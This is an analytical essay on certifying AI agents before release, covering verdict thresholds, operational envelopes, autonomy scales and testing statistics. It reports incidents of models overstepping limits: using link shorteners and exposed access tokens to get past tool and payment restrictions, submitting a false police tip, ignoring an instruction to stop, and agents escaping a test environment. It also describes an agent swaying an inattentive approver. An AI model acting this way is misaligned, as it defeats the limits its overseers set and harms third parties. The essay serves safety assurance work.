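# Certifying AI agents before release: graduated verdicts and the limits of machine-verifiable attestation

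## What does it mean to certify an AI agent before release?

Certifying an AI agent before release means deciding whether it may be used in an organisation's live systems. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks. A certifier tests one named version of the agent for one stated job, reaches a verdict and signs a certificate that records the test and the verdict. Software called a deployment gate then allows the agent into live use or blocks it, depending on the verdict. Aviation, medical devices and cars have long had standards that require structured checks of software before release. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that no equivalent standard exists for the agents that banks, insurers and hospitals are starting to use. Most proposals for one have not yet been put into practice.

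### An agent is more than its model

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent combines a model with instructions, tools and permissions so that it can also act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans. The harness, a layer of software around the model, turns its output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. The scaffold is further software that gives the model access to particular tools, stored memory and outside services. Together they run in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without that loop as an agent.

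A certifier has to test more than the model, because two companies can build agents on the same model with very different risks. One agent might have read-only access to customer records, while the other can move money. The harness may also contain checkpoints where a person must approve an action, and removing one lets the agent do more on its own even if the model stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore ties a certificate to the model, prompts and tools together, and to the environment in which they work, so adding a single tool can require a renewal.

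A certifier also needs a definition of "agent". AIUC-1, a commercial certification scheme that a start-up launched in 2025, does not define the term, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides which of its products counts as an agent and which one to submit for certification.

### A bank's anti-money-laundering agent

Luong Tuan and Sanyal give the example of an agent that watches for money laundering at a US bank. It is allowed to flag suspicious transactions, file reports on currency transactions above $10,000 and on suspicious activity, and escalate cases to a person, but not to approve loans or execute trades. These limits are part of its operational envelope, the written scope of the certificate.

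Failures of such an agent can go unnoticed. Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe a related agent at a Vietnamese commercial bank that ran in shadow mode, alongside the bank's real work but without controlling it. It processed 27 customer-onboarding cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured conversion rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. They write that Vietnamese law holds the bank, not the vendor, liable for a missed match. They credit their "simulation gate" with catching the fault, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in the same paper that the gate is a proposed design. The case is more useful as an example of how these agents fail than as evidence that the gate works.

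### Test result, audit report, certificate, licence

Suppose a certifier runs 100 scenarios with currency transactions just above $10,000, and the agent files the required report in 96 of them. That count is a test result, and whether it is good enough is a separate question. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary, defines testing as determining some characteristic of an object according to a procedure.

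In an audit, auditors first fix the requirements, then gather information and judge how far the agent meets them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies and says the audit report should cover scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers of the report still have to decide what to do.

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines attestation as issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that an object has demonstrably met its requirements. Certification is attestation by a third party, in the wording that Gaia-X's *Certification* page takes from the 2020 standard. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. Testing by the vendor of the anti-money-laundering agent is a first-party assessment, even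 if the vendor hires and controls an outside consultant to do the work. Testing by the bank before it buys the agent is a second-party assessment.

The AI proposals use these terms a little more broadly. In them, an attestation can be any signed statement of fact that a third party can check, whether a person, an organisation or a hardware chip signed it. Their certificates can also record a rejection, whereas the IEC's definition covers only a statement that the object passed.

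According to the IEC, a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so any such force has to come from a statute, a regulator or a contract. The US federal Administrative Procedure Act counts an agency's certificate as a form of "license", meaning a permission. A certificate can therefore be a private opinion or a public permission, depending on who issued it. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, complains that AI audits "produce reports, not licenses" and proposes a signed certificate that regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators would treat as a licence to operate. Signing the certificate is easier than getting those institutions to honour it, which is a legal and commercial task that cryptography does not help with.

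Three services that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 14 October 2026 show these distinctions in commercial practice. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI tests customers' language-model applications and gives them an evaluation of the results and weaknesses. Customers who pass its risk-management assessment receive a certificate and a BSI mark, but neither replaces a legally required assessment. BSI also hopes to issue formal certificates for high-risk biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, but it can only help firms prepare until it is officially designated.

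### Three verdicts at the gate

A graduated verdict allows more outcomes than pass and fail. In Luong Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent behaved acceptably (the pass rate) determines the verdict. An approved agent goes into live use, a rejected agent does not, and an agent with a conditional verdict waits until an authorised person has reviewed the case and agreed to release it.

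Saparning has the same three outcomes, but its middle one means that the operator may run the system only under stated constraints, such as extra logging, a human veto or an earlier reassessment.

The two readings lead to different results if, for example, the bank's agent performs well except on Vietnamese names. Under the first reading, a reviewer can look at the results and release the agent unchanged, which makes someone answerable for the decision but doesn't fix the fault. Under the second, the certificate could require a person to screen every such name for as long as the agent runs, which reduces the risk if the live system enforces that requirement.

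Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose enforcing their gate in production and in customers' private clouds, but not in staging or development. They want it in the infrastructure beneath the application, so that application code cannot bypass it. So far they have tried out generating test scenarios and using a language model as judge. They describe the gate itself and the software that would run the simulations as proposed designs.

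### Why people want certificates now

The main proposals are recent. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed autonomy certificates, in which a third party limits how independently an agent may act. Saparning's AI Deployment Authorisation Score followed in January 2026 and the Trust Certificate in June 2026.

Reid and colleagues report that firms already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code for live products. Some of these systems have gone wrong in public. *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, an article in The Straits Times, lists several cases. In one, an experimental OpenAI agent reached non-public information in an Australian government system. In another, an agent booking a gym class exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched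 the kit on 14 October 2026 to help firms test, among other things, whether an agent stays within its permissions.

The best-known incident is a poor argument for a deployment gate, though. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, had escaped from a testing environment, so a gate that is inactive during development would not have stopped them.

Commercial demand may turn out to matter more than the incidents. Biometric Update reports that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly ask for outside evidence. BSI, which sells external validation of AI tools, cites a survey in which 67 percent of business leaders said such validation would make them trust the tools more. Saparning argues that without a clear authorisation, regulators cannot enforce at scale, insurers cannot price the risk and operators cannot find out whether they may proceed. Brundage and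 colleagues add that publishing more information would not be enough, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent experts to examine those details and publish conclusions.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal argue for certification before release because they see the alternatives as weak. Monitoring after release catches harm only once it has happened, having a person approve each step creates bottlenecks, and prompt instructions can fail under attack. These are fair points, though Luong Tuan has an interest in the conclusion, having founded the company that develops the platform behind the Trust Certificate.

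### The case for authorising actions instead

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, argues that certifying agents targets the wrong thing. He argues that society sets requirements for physicians at the point of action rather than monitoring how they reason. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, a physician needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). He would likewise require an agent to produce signed evidence for each consequential act. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) takes a similar approach, using software that allows, denies or escalates each tool call before it runs. This approach is attractive because it only requires someone to establish the facts of the case at hand, rather than predict how an agent will behave in every future situation.

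The physician example does not fit this view well, because a prescriber must obtain a DEA registration in advance, and this licence is needed in addition to the facts of the case. Similarly, each decision in *Before the Tool Call* uses an "agent passport" that includes an assurance level, which somebody must have assessed beforehand.

The bank's agent shows another difficulty. An agent that fails to flag a suspicious transfer takes no action, so there is nothing to authorise or deny. A bank could demand independent sanctions evidence before it opens any account, which might have caught the two missed matches in Vietnam. It is less clear what evidence the bank could demand when the agent never raises an alert about an existing customer. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his model would not stop an agent from splitting a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and that collecting evidence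 for every routine action may not be worthwhile.

Some proposals fall in between. *Delegation Rights* (2026) keeps certification but ties it to a specific task, so that permission to compare products does not extend to paying for them. Its assessment covers whether the agent stayed within its authorised limits as well as whether it finished the job. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would continuously recalculate an agent's authority from current evidence, because circumstances can change even when the agent does not. For example, a trading agent that passed an evaluation that assumed calm markets may not be fit to trade unsupervised in a crash.

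### From a valid signature to safe operation

A bank that receives a certificate for its anti-money-laundering agent can have software check the signature almost at once. Before that signature is evidence that the agent will operate safely, six claims have to hold together:

1. The certificate is genuine. The named certifier signed it and nobody has altered it since.
2. The running agent is the one that the certifier tested, down to the model version, the instructions and the tools.
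3. The certifier ran the tests and reported them as stated, without leaving out the failures.
4. The tests cover the scope. If the certificate extends to sanctions screening for Vietnamese customers, the tests included Vietnamese names.
5. The results carry over to real use, so that the agent handles real customers as it handled invented ones.
6. Nothing material has changed since, in the agent, in the rules it applies or in the conditions around it.

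Later sections test these six claims. Small doubts about each add up quickly. If each claim independently had a 95 percent chance of being true (an invented figure), the chance that all six are true would be about 74 percent.

Software can verify only part of the list. The machine-verifiable parts are the signature, the dates and the hashes (short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file), which cover most of the first claim and some of the second. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his own scheme has the same limit, since a check can confirm who signed a statement but not that the statement is true.

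ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about events that have already occurred or results that already exist, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Records and inspection can in principle verify that the certifier ran the tests and reported them honestly. The claim that the agent will treat next month's customers as it treated the test cases can only be validated, so the most anyone can show is that it is plausible. The sixth claim needs checking for as long as the agent runs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can be accurate when it is made but misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

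## What exactly does a certificate approve?

A certifier can only test an agent against a scope that somebody has written down. Luong Tuan and Sanyal write the operational envelope as a tuple, an ordered list with five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

They fill in all five for the anti-money-laundering agent.

| Part | What it covers | Entry for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions (Π) | Actions the agent may take | Flag a suspicious transaction, file a currency transaction report, file a suspicious activity report, escalate |
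| Domain scope (Σ) | Subjects it may reason about | Anti-money-laundering rules, customer identity checks, sanctions |
| Safety properties (Φ) | Conditions that must hold in every run | Never disclose a suspicious activity report to its subject; always verify identity before account access |
| Governance rules (Γ) | Regulations that bound its decisions | Federal regulations at 31 CFR 1010–1020 and guidance from two US financial regulators |
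| Autonomy level (Λ) | How far it may act without a person | L2, "execute", on a scale from L0 to L3 |

The first four entries come from an ontology, here a machine-readable description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. For instance, the agent's permissions follow from the approval authority of its job role. The autonomy level comes from the agent's configuration, so whoever configures the agent chooses it.

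Luong Tuan and Sanyal use the same ontology to generate the test scenarios. That saves work, but a regulation missing from the ontology will be missing from both the scope and the tests. They acknowledge that such an omission creates a systematic blind spot.

### When a run complies

A run of the agent is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. It complies with the envelope if four conditions hold at every step i:

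- aᵢ ∈ Π: the action is on the list of permissions.
- domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ: the agent is working only on subjects within its scope.
- φ(sᵢ) is true for every safety property φ in Φ.
- γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) is true for every governance rule γ in Γ.

A single breach makes the whole run non-compliant. If the agent handles 999 transactions correctly and then tries to execute a trade, the run fails because the agent's permissions don't allow trades.

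These conditions do not include the autonomy level. At L2, the bank's agent should escalate when it is unsure, but a run in which it filed a report despite being unsure could still comply, because filing reports is on the list. To certify the level, someone would have to add the duty to escalate to the safety properties or test it separately.

Omissions are awkward here too, since a missing report has no step to check. Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose a richer notation for such cases, with operators for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). Their example is the duty to report large cash transactions:

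□(amount > 10000 ⟹ ◇ file_ctr)

The formula requires the agent to eventually file a currency transaction report whenever an amount exceeds $10,000. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a monitor can never establish a violation while the agent is still running. Until the report is filed, the proposed monitor would count the case as inconclusive and advance a watchdog counter. The formula also omits the word "cash", so it would require a currency report for a $12,000 wire transfer. Both faults are easy to repair, but they show that a formal scope can be precise and still differ from the law it is meant to capture.

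### Approving a deployment

Saparning's AI Deployment Authorisation Score applies to a deployment, which he writes as S = (M, D, A, H, C, U). For the bank's agent, M would be the language model, D the data used to train and run it, and A its four permitted actions. H would be the arrangement under which investigators take over escalated cases, C the technical controls and shutdown mechanism, and U the intended use, monitoring transactions for money laundering. The certifier assesses all this for a particular jurisdiction. In *Safe, as They See It*, a consultant's commentary, Brinsa (2026) also wants approval to cover the model, its permitted actions and its controls together.

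The two tuples both cover permitted actions and use, but otherwise differ. Saparning's identifies what the certifier approved, including the people and the off switch. If the bank dismissed the investigators who handle escalations, H would change and the bank would be running a different deployment. The Trust Certificate's envelope would stay the same, because its only entry for people is the label L2. The certificate identifies the model and code separately, through its signature. Saparning's tuple has no place for a rule such as "never disclose a suspicious activity report". He would judge conduct through scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, which are harder to check against a particular run than a rule is. A useful certificate would need both a description of the deployment and rules for its conduct.

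Saparning also expects one body of evidence to serve several jurisdictions, with the same tests but different thresholds. The fault at the Vietnamese bank counts against this, because an agent that loses the accents in Vietnamese names could do well on tests full of American names. A stricter threshold would not expose the problem.

### What infrastructure can enforce

The bank can enforce part of the envelope without relying on the model's behaviour. If the agent has no trading tool and no credentials for the trading system, it cannot trade directly, whatever an attacker types into it. A certifier can confirm this by inspecting the configuration, and the finding holds for every run until the configuration changes.

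"Never disclose a suspicious activity report to its subject" is a rule about behaviour. An agent that writes free text could break it with a plain statement, a hint about why a payment is late, or a note that a branch employee later reads aloud. No list of forbidden words would catch all of these. The certifier has to try many situations and judge what the agent writes, and the result is direct evidence only about the situations tried. Domain scope is also mostly a matter of behaviour, because the bank can withhold data about other subjects but cannot directly control what the model reasons about.

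A bank can often turn a rule about behaviour into a technical limit. The account system can refuse access until it holds a completed identity check. Ordinary code can compare the day's cash transactions with the reports filed and raise an alarm if one is missing. Giving the agent no way to message customers removes its most direct way to disclose a report, and none of the four permitted actions in the example sends such a message. The envelope has no field for recording which rules the bank enforces this way and which rest on test results, though a buyer could learn a good deal from one.

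Even technical limits restrict an agent only as much as its tools allow. A tool that files a currency transaction report does one thing, but a web browser can do almost anything a website permits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several ways its Claude models went beyond what the company intended. Some used link shorteners to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, these were length limits that Anthropic had set partly to block injection attacks. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser. It used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally carried a fee.

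Fetching web pages was permitted in these cases, so a list of permissions that included "fetch web pages" without further limits would have allowed much of what happened. The certificate is therefore strongest for agents with a few narrow tools, like the bank's. For an agent that can use a browser or run code, even the protection given by the list of permissions depends heavily on how the model behaves.

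### Two scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from how much it does alone. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has few powers, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent may have many tools but ask its user before each important step. This distinction supports listing permissions and autonomy separately in the envelope.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines five levels by the role that the user plays. It illustrates them with an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the lowest level, the user does the research and calls on the agent for summaries or search terms. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over at any time. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's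 plan and suggests literature to explore. As an approver, the user supplies a password or approves the format of the report. As an observer, the user receives the finished report and has no control over the agent except an emergency off switch.

| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Control the agent must offer | Closest level (Luong Tuan and Sanyal) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans, and calls on the agent or approves before it acts | L0, suggest: a person approves every action |
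| L2, collaborator | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | Between L0 and L1 |
| L3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as approval | L1, plan: a person approves the agent's plan |
| L4, approver | Requests for approval, with conditions the user can set | L2, execute: the agent acts within limits and escalates when unsure |
| L5, observer | Emergency off switch | L3, delegate: the agent acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards |

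The match in the last column is approximate, and the same label can mean very different things. "L3" is an agent that consults its user on one scale and a fully autonomous agent on the other. Luong Tuan and Sanyal also use "L3" for the authority of the person who reviews a conditional verdict. A certificate that gives a level without naming the scale could badly mislead a buyer.

The bank's agent is at L2 on the Trust Certificate's scale, so it escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. Feng and colleagues' approver can instead set conditions in advance, such as a mandatory check before certain actions. The difference matters when the agent is confident but wrong. An agent with the Vietnamese bank's fault may be confident that a name is absent from the sanctions list, and would then clear the customer without escalating. A rule requiring a person to check every converted name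 would have caught that case, but only if somebody had thought to set it.

Feng and colleagues consider the approver arrangement best for work that involves many lower-stakes decisions. Filing a routine cash report might qualify, but clearing a possible sanctions match would not. The envelope has one autonomy level for the whole agent, but a separate level for each permitted action would suit the bank better.

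### Certifying the level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that specifies the highest level, on their five-level scale, at which an agent may operate. Other developers and agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata before they work with it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue the certificate.

To obtain a certificate, a developer gives the certifier a working agent on a private deployment and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. An autonomy case also has objectives, arguments, evidence and a stated scope, but it argues that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier runs its own private tests against those objectives. If the agent meets them, the certifier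 issues the certificate. Otherwise, it asks the developer to revise the agent or the case.

"No higher" is the difficult part to show. For an agent at the consultant level, the developer has to argue that it will not continue alone when it should ask the user. Inspection can settle much of this if the surrounding software withholds a tool until the user replies. But if the model itself decides when to ask, the developer has to argue from a sample of its behaviour.

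For the testing, Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works on benchmark tasks with a standby user, either a person or another AI agent. The certifier chooses a success threshold T and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent without any help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, classify it as L5.
2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with the user giving approvals and rejections, as an L4 user would. If that is still too little, add the feedback of an L3 user, and continue down the scale until the agent reaches T. The user records every intervention.
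3. Read the records and assign the level that fits the help the agent needed.

Suppose T is 90 percent (all figures here are invented). The bank's agent scores 72 percent alone, 84 percent with approvals and 93 percent when an investigator also answers its questions. The certifier would classify it as L3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. An L1 result takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the expected level to save money, then reducing the user's involvement if the agent succeeds and increasing it if the agent fails.

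The procedure is flawed because Feng and colleagues want to measure how much involvement an agent requests, but the steps measure how much it needs to succeed. A poor agent that never asks for help but needs a great deal of it could be rated at a low level of autonomy, even though it acts alone whenever it can. A very capable agent might pass the first round and count as L5, even though its developer designed it to consult the user in normal work. A certificate that limits autonomy should depend mainly on whether the agent stops when it ought to. The logs could provide evidence of this if the certifier included tasks in which stopping was the correct response. Feng and colleagues report no trial of the method.

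### More autonomy, more testing

Luong Tuan and Sanyal require stricter testing for agents that act more independently. For any two levels where Λⱼ is higher than Λᵢ:

|S(Λⱼ)| > |S(Λᵢ)| and θ(Λⱼ) > θ(Λᵢ)

S is the set of test scenarios and θ is the pass rate the agent must reach. An agent moving from L1 to L2 would face more scenarios and have to pass a larger share of them. The reasoning is that fewer people will be able to catch its mistakes. Luong Tuan and Sanyal adopt the rule as a design requirement and do not claim to have derived it. They don't say how many scenarios each level needs, and the thresholds they publish are the same for every level.

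They cite avionics software as a precedent. The DO-178C standard has five software levels, from A to E, based on how serious a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A requires a demanding form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "file a report if the transaction is in cash and exceeds $10,000", testers would need one pair of cases that differ only in the form of payment and another pair that differ only in the amount, with the result changing within each pair.

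The precedent supports matching the effort to the risk, but it differs from the proposed rule in two ways. DO-178C grades software by the harm a failure could do, whereas Luong Tuan and Sanyal's rule uses only autonomy. An L2 agent that sorts office post would need no less testing under that rule alone than one that screens for sanctions. (Luong Tuan and Sanyal do consider the consequences of failure when choosing between methods that range from simulation to mathematical proof.) MC/DC also specifies what the tests must exercise, whereas the proposed rule requires only more scenarios, so a certifier could satisfy it by adding easy ones. Testers cannot apply MC/DC directly to a language model's choices, however, because the model has no written-out conditions to vary one by one.

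Feng and colleagues would change the content of the tests as well. For their L4 and L5 agents, they suggest examining the components that handle long-term planning more rigorously. For L2 and L3 agents, they would concentrate on the components that decide when and how to ask the user. This seems a better principle than counting scenarios, because the safety of an agent that depends on human help is limited by how well it can ask for that help.

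### Approval without reading

All of this gives credit for human supervision, so it matters whether the human pays attention. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents at their approver level, but offer no data on how common it is. They also worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions.

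As an invented example, suppose the bank's agent sends an employee 300 requests a day, and checking one properly takes two minutes. That is ten hours of work, so the employee has to skim or fall behind. If 2 percent of the requests are wrong and the employee properly checks only a third of them, about four of the six errors get through each day, though the records would show that a person approved all 300 requests.

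The rule that ties testing to autonomy makes this worse. An agent at a lower level faces fewer tests and an easier threshold on the assumption that a person will catch what the tests missed. If that person approves everything, the agent in effect works at a higher level than it was tested for. Luong Tuan and Sanyal criticise human review for shifting the burden to people who may lack expertise in the field, yet their conditional verdict depends on a human reviewer.

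A certifier could also test the approver by mixing requests with known errors into the genuine ones and counting how many of those the employee rejects. The result would describe this bank's staff and workload, so another bank could not rely on it. Saparning's tuple has a place for that information under H, and his control score is meant to reflect how reliable human intervention is, but he does not specify a test of the people who intervene.

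### The police tip form

A recent incident shows how a carefully limited task can still fail to cover the action that matters. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, though nobody had asked it about a murder. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which quotes the company's report. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", but the page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal notes. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. A filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

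Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The model was taking part in an automated test, so no certificate was involved. But if someone had turned those instructions into an envelope, with a browser as the permitted tool and the prohibitions as safety properties, the run would arguably have complied with it. A false murder tip could be considered destructive, since it might waste detectives' time or mislead a grieving family, so compliance would depend on how the model, or whoever judges the test, interprets "destructive".

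A list of permissions should be safer than a list of prohibitions, because it excludes anything that nobody thought to mention. If the permitted actions had been "open a page" and "read it", the browser software could have blocked the tip. But the list has to be specific enough, because a model allowed to type and click can submit most forms on the web. Banning every form would also disable search boxes, which a model performing tasks on random websites would often need.

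Another prohibition might not have been enough either. Search Engine Journal reports that in a separate evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought clearer task boundaries might have prevented some of its models' failures, while conceding that Claude encounters ambiguous and impossible tasks every day.

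Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content in the tip form and was not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change that view. The company discovered the submission on 28 September, ten weeks after it was made. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company told the police it had ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a sensible limit for a test and one that infrastructure can enforce. A company that sells a browsing agent cannot cut off the agent's internet access, so its certificate would still depend on what the model does when it comes across a form.

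## How is the verdict decided, and how often is it wrong?

Once the bank's agent has run through its test scenarios, the certifier has to turn the results into a verdict. Luong Tuan and Sanyal use a single number, the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Approved |
| At least 0.80 but below 0.95 | Conditional: an authorised person must review the case |
| Below 0.80 | Rejected |

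A language model, called the LLM judge, decides whether the agent passed each scenario. It checks whether the agent applied the right regulations, used terms and figures correctly, stayed within its envelope and resisted manipulation.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal call both thresholds illustrative and acknowledge that nobody has calibrated them against incidents in real use. Calibrating them would mean releasing agents with a range of pass rates and counting what went wrong with each, which would be slow and, for the weaker agents, risky. They also say that no agent in their pilot reached 0.95, but the pilot mainly compared ways of generating tests, and its published results don't include any agent's pass rate.

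### Five scores and a minimum

Saparning gives a deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (R), alignment (A), externality or effects on third parties (E), control (C) and auditability (T). His rule for high-risk uses is:

Approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, otherwise deny

The threshold τ depends on the jurisdiction and the use. A high score on one dimension cannot make up for a low score on another. If the bank's agent scored 95 on four dimensions and 20 on control, its average would be 80, but the rule would deny it.

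For safety-critical uses, Saparning also requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval, the range of values that the data reasonably support, to clear the threshold. An agent can therefore fail because there is too little evidence as well as because its results are bad. Before scoring, the certifier checks that all the required evidence is present. Saparning would allow other rules for other uses, such as a weighted average for low-risk office work.

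The formula has two defects. It yields only "approved" or "denied", although the text names three outcomes, so certifiers have no rule for when to approve with conditions. Saparning also defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the formula requires a high risk score for approval. Read literally, it would reject the bank's agent because its risk is too low. The formula also requires a high score for externality, which he defines as the magnitude of the effects on third parties.

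Saparning presumably means both scales to run the other way, and a second threshold would supply the missing outcome. But a certifier who programmed the formula as printed would approve the wrong systems. He doesn't publish numerical thresholds or report scoring a real deployment, so nobody knows how many agents his rule would approve.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the bank's agent passes 29 of 30 scenarios. In the one it fails, it tells a customer that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report about him. Its pass rate is 97 percent, so the Trust Certificate's verdict is "approved".

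That one disclosure makes the run non-compliant under the envelope, but the verdict formula gives it the same weight as a miscalculated business metric. The agent could make 15 such disclosures across 300 scenarios and still be approved.

Saparning's minimum stops a good audit trail from offsetting poor control, but each of the five scores still summarises many results. If the risk score is an average over test scenarios, it can hide the disclosure.

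A veto on named failures fixes this. The certifier lists the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, such as disclosing a report or opening an account without an identity check. One confirmed instance of any of them blocks approval, whatever the pass rate. The safety properties in the envelope are an obvious place to start the list.

However, a veto is reliable only with enough tests. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's method generates at least two scenarios for each regulation. An agent that discloses reports in 10 percent of the relevant situations would pass two such tests 81 percent of the time. The certifier would need 29 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disclosure, and 299 if the agent disclosed reports in only 1 percent of situations.

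Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe a possible extension that would suit this purpose. It requires a named property to hold with probability at least 1 − δ over runs of limited length. The certifier could choose a very small δ for disclosures and a larger one for clumsy wording. Luong Tuan and Sanyal suggest using tools that calculate such probabilities from a model of the system. But language-model agents, as they note, lack the well-defined transitions that classical model checking assumes, so a certifier would probably have to estimate the probability from repeated tests.

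### Approval after 30 scenarios

Each test suite in the pilot had 30 scenarios. At that size the agent needs 29 passes for approval, since 28 out of 30 is only 93 percent. If p is the agent's true pass rate, meaning the share it would pass over an unlimited supply of similar scenarios, and the results are independent, then:

P(approved) = p³⁰ + 30 × p²⁹ × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance of a perfect score, and the second is the chance of exactly one failure. For an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90, the terms are 0.042 and 0.141, so the certifier would approve it about 18 percent of the time even though it belongs in the conditional band. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.97 should be approved, but the certifier would not approve it about 23 percent of the time.

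With 300 scenarios, approval takes 285 passes and the errors shrink:

| True pass rate | Chance of approval, 30 scenarios | Chance of approval, 300 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 0.93 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.97 | 77% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Testing with more scenarios narrows the range of agents whose verdicts depend much on luck, but the verdict for an agent exactly on the threshold remains close to a coin toss.

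The share of approvals that are mistaken also depends on which agents apply. Suppose 100 agents apply, half with a true pass rate of 0.97 and half with 0.90. If the certifier tests each agent on 30 scenarios, it would approve about 39 of the better agents and 9 of the weaker ones, so roughly one approval in five would be a mistake. If it tests each agent on 300 scenarios, mistaken approvals would be rare.

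A certifier could make the verdict stricter by combining Saparning's lower-bound condition with the Trust Certificate's threshold. After 29 passes out of 30, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the true pass rate is only about 0.85. Even a perfect 30 gives a bound of 0.905, so no agent could qualify on a suite of that size. An agent would need to pass 59 scenarios without a failure, or at least 292 out of 300. A bank using this rule would wrongly reject more good agents, but it would have much better grounds for trusting the ones it accepted.

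### Retries, near-duplicates and a lenient judge

These figures assume a single attempt, independent scenarios and a judge that never errs. Real certification could fall short on all three counts.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal set no limit on how often a developer may resubmit. If the developer of the 0.90 agent changes nothing and asks for a new set of 30 scenarios after each failure, the chance of approval is 46 percent within three attempts and 64 percent within five. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts came before it.

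Similar scenarios provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 30 scenarios are ten problems in three wordings each, and the agent either passes or fails all three versions of a problem. It then has to get all ten problems right, because failing one means failing three scenarios. The 0.90 agent would succeed 35 percent of the time instead of 18 percent. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's generator removes duplicates, but two differently worded scenarios can still test the same weakness.

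An error by the judge is worse in one respect, because a larger suite doesn't cancel it out. If the judge overlooks three failures in ten, an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 will look like one at 0.93. Its chance of approval rises from 18 to 37 percent with 30 scenarios, and from 0.1 to 10 percent with 300. A judge can also be too strict. If it wrongly fails 5 percent of good answers, even a flawless agent will score close to the approval threshold.

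### A perfect record on 1,800 tests

A certifier might avoid some of these difficulties by demanding many tests and no failures. If an agent fails at a rate f, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 1,800 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.17 percent, or about 17 failures a day if the bank's agent makes 10,000 decisions daily. The true number may be much lower, but the tests alone can't show that. A single failure among the 1,800 would raise the limit to about 26 a day.

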